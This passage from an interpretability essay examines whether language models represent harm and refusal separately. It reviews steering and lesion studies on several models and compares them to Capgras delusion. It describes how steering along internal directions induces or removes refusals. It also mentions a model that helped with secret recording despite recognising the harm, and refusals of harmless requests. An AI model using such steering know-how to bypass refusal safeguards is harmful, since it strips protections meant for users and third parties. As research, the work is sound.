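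Sarvam-30B seems to represent harm and refusal largely separately, though recognising harm can lead to refusal. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that the cosine between the model's harm and refusal directions never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value at any layer. Adding the harm direction at every generation step made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the previously answered harmful requests. Adding the harm direction worked far better at layer 8 (93%) than at layer 14 (29%), as we'd expect if the middle layers determine whether the model refuses and later layers produce the refusal.

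The angle also depends on where researchers measure it. *HARC* (2026) reports that the cosine between the two directions varies from layer to layer in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson's value of 0.16 comes from comparing signals at different positions. The cosine was 0.49 within the model's written reasoning and 0.977 at the last token of the request, where both directions came from overlapping sets of requests. Small cosines are common in a space with thousands of dimensions, because it has room for many directions nearly at right angles. In OLMo, two unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.012.

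A wide angle between two directions also does not guarantee that they have different functions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts and found that steering along them had broadly similar effects, despite the angles between them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter standard called representational independence, under which intervening on one direction must not change how strongly the network represents the other. The harm and refusal axes in the example above would fail this standard, because changing H changes R.

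### Four cells, three of them partly filled

The table compares what a double dissociation would require with what the studies found.

| Intervention | Judgement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| On the harm signal | Should change. It did in Zhao and colleagues' models and in Qwen2.5-14B, but not reliably in Llama 3.1. | Should stay the same. It usually changed. |
| On the refusal signal | Should stay the same. Zhao and colleagues' test is ambiguous; moral judgement held up in OLMo but not in Llama 3.1. | Should change. It did in Zhao and colleagues' models, but not reliably in Sarvam-30B. |

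The main gap is in the upper right cell. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) claims a double dissociation, but raising the harm signal left refusal rare only in Llama 3.1. Mistral and Qwen2.5 refused in over 93% of the cases where raising the signal made them interpret a request as harmful. The evidence in the lower row is also uneven. Kompella and Mahajan's refusal direction distinguished refused from answered requests well, but steering along it produced a refusal in at most one of five cases.

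This leaves a possible single dissociation, in which refusal changes but judgement does not. A simple chain from recognition to refusal would produce that result, because damage to a later step leaves the earlier ones intact. Such a chain less easily explains Zhao and colleagues' harmless requests, which the model refused although it seemed to register them as harmless. Something else must have contributed to refusal in those cases, perhaps an alarming word like "kill" in a question about closing a computer program.

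Refusals unrelated to harm could be used to fill the upper right cell. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separated two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2: refusals of harmful content and refusals of requests about the model itself. The effects were most distinct at layer 20, and by layer 31 an intervention on the first kind also affected the second. The study notes that this could mean two refusal circuits or only two upstream classifiers. Either way, a lesion of harm recognition should leave the second kind of refusal intact. The lesioned model should also still refuse a harmful request if someone tells it plainly that the request is harmful. If it does, the lesion has spared refusal and removed only the model's own ability to detect harm.

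### Whether refusal is a goal

Even a complete double dissociation between recognising harm and refusing might not separate competence from a goal. Recognising harm is a skill, and models seem to learn much of it from ordinary text. In OLMo, the moral subspace reached nearly its final form during pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest precursor from pretraining, so later training must have built most of it. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harm directions from late in pretraining can already steer the finished model, though less effectively than directions from later stages. But a response that training adds late could be either a goal or a habit of producing certain sentences.

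The bomb question suggests that the refusal direction reflects a habit rather than a goal of preventing harm. If it reflected that goal, strengthening it should make the model say more firmly that a bomb could cause harm. Instead, the model answered "No". A reader of the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* raised a similar objection, that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may act more shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens directly.

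This argument applies to one direction, not to everything that makes a model refuse. In Llama 3.1, refusal seems to take account of broad moral content, which is closer to what we'd want from a goal of avoiding harm, but refusal triggered by a wider range of content can still be a habit. Better evidence of a goal would be that the model uses different means to the same end. If a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach, a habit triggered by talk of poison would produce a refusal, while a goal of preventing harm would produce an answer. Researchers could also let a model choose between two plans that differ only in how much harm they cause, with no occasion to refuse either. If a lesion that abolishes refusal also makes the model indifferent between the plans, the lesion has damaged something more like a goal.

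### Where the Capgras comparison fails

A model that answers a request it recognises as harmful resembles a Capgras patient. Baichuan refused a request and then judged it harmless, which resembles face blindness with an intact skin response. None of those patients corresponds to a model that refuses a request that is actually harmless. The counterpart would be a person whose skin responds to a stranger as it does to family.

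In Capgras delusion, the missing response seems to alter what the patient believes. A model can fail to refuse without a similar change. When Gemini received the request about secret recording, it correctly described the harm and who would suffer it, but still helped. This more closely resembles the patients with frontal damage, who lacked the response but had no delusion.

The comparison is also limited because tests of how a model judges a request and whether it refuses don't measure whether it is trying to prevent harm. The face tests don't measure a man's attachment to his wife either, but he had that attachment before his injury, and researchers can look for signs that it survived. With a model, they would have to show that it had the goal of preventing harm before they could test whether it had lost that goal.
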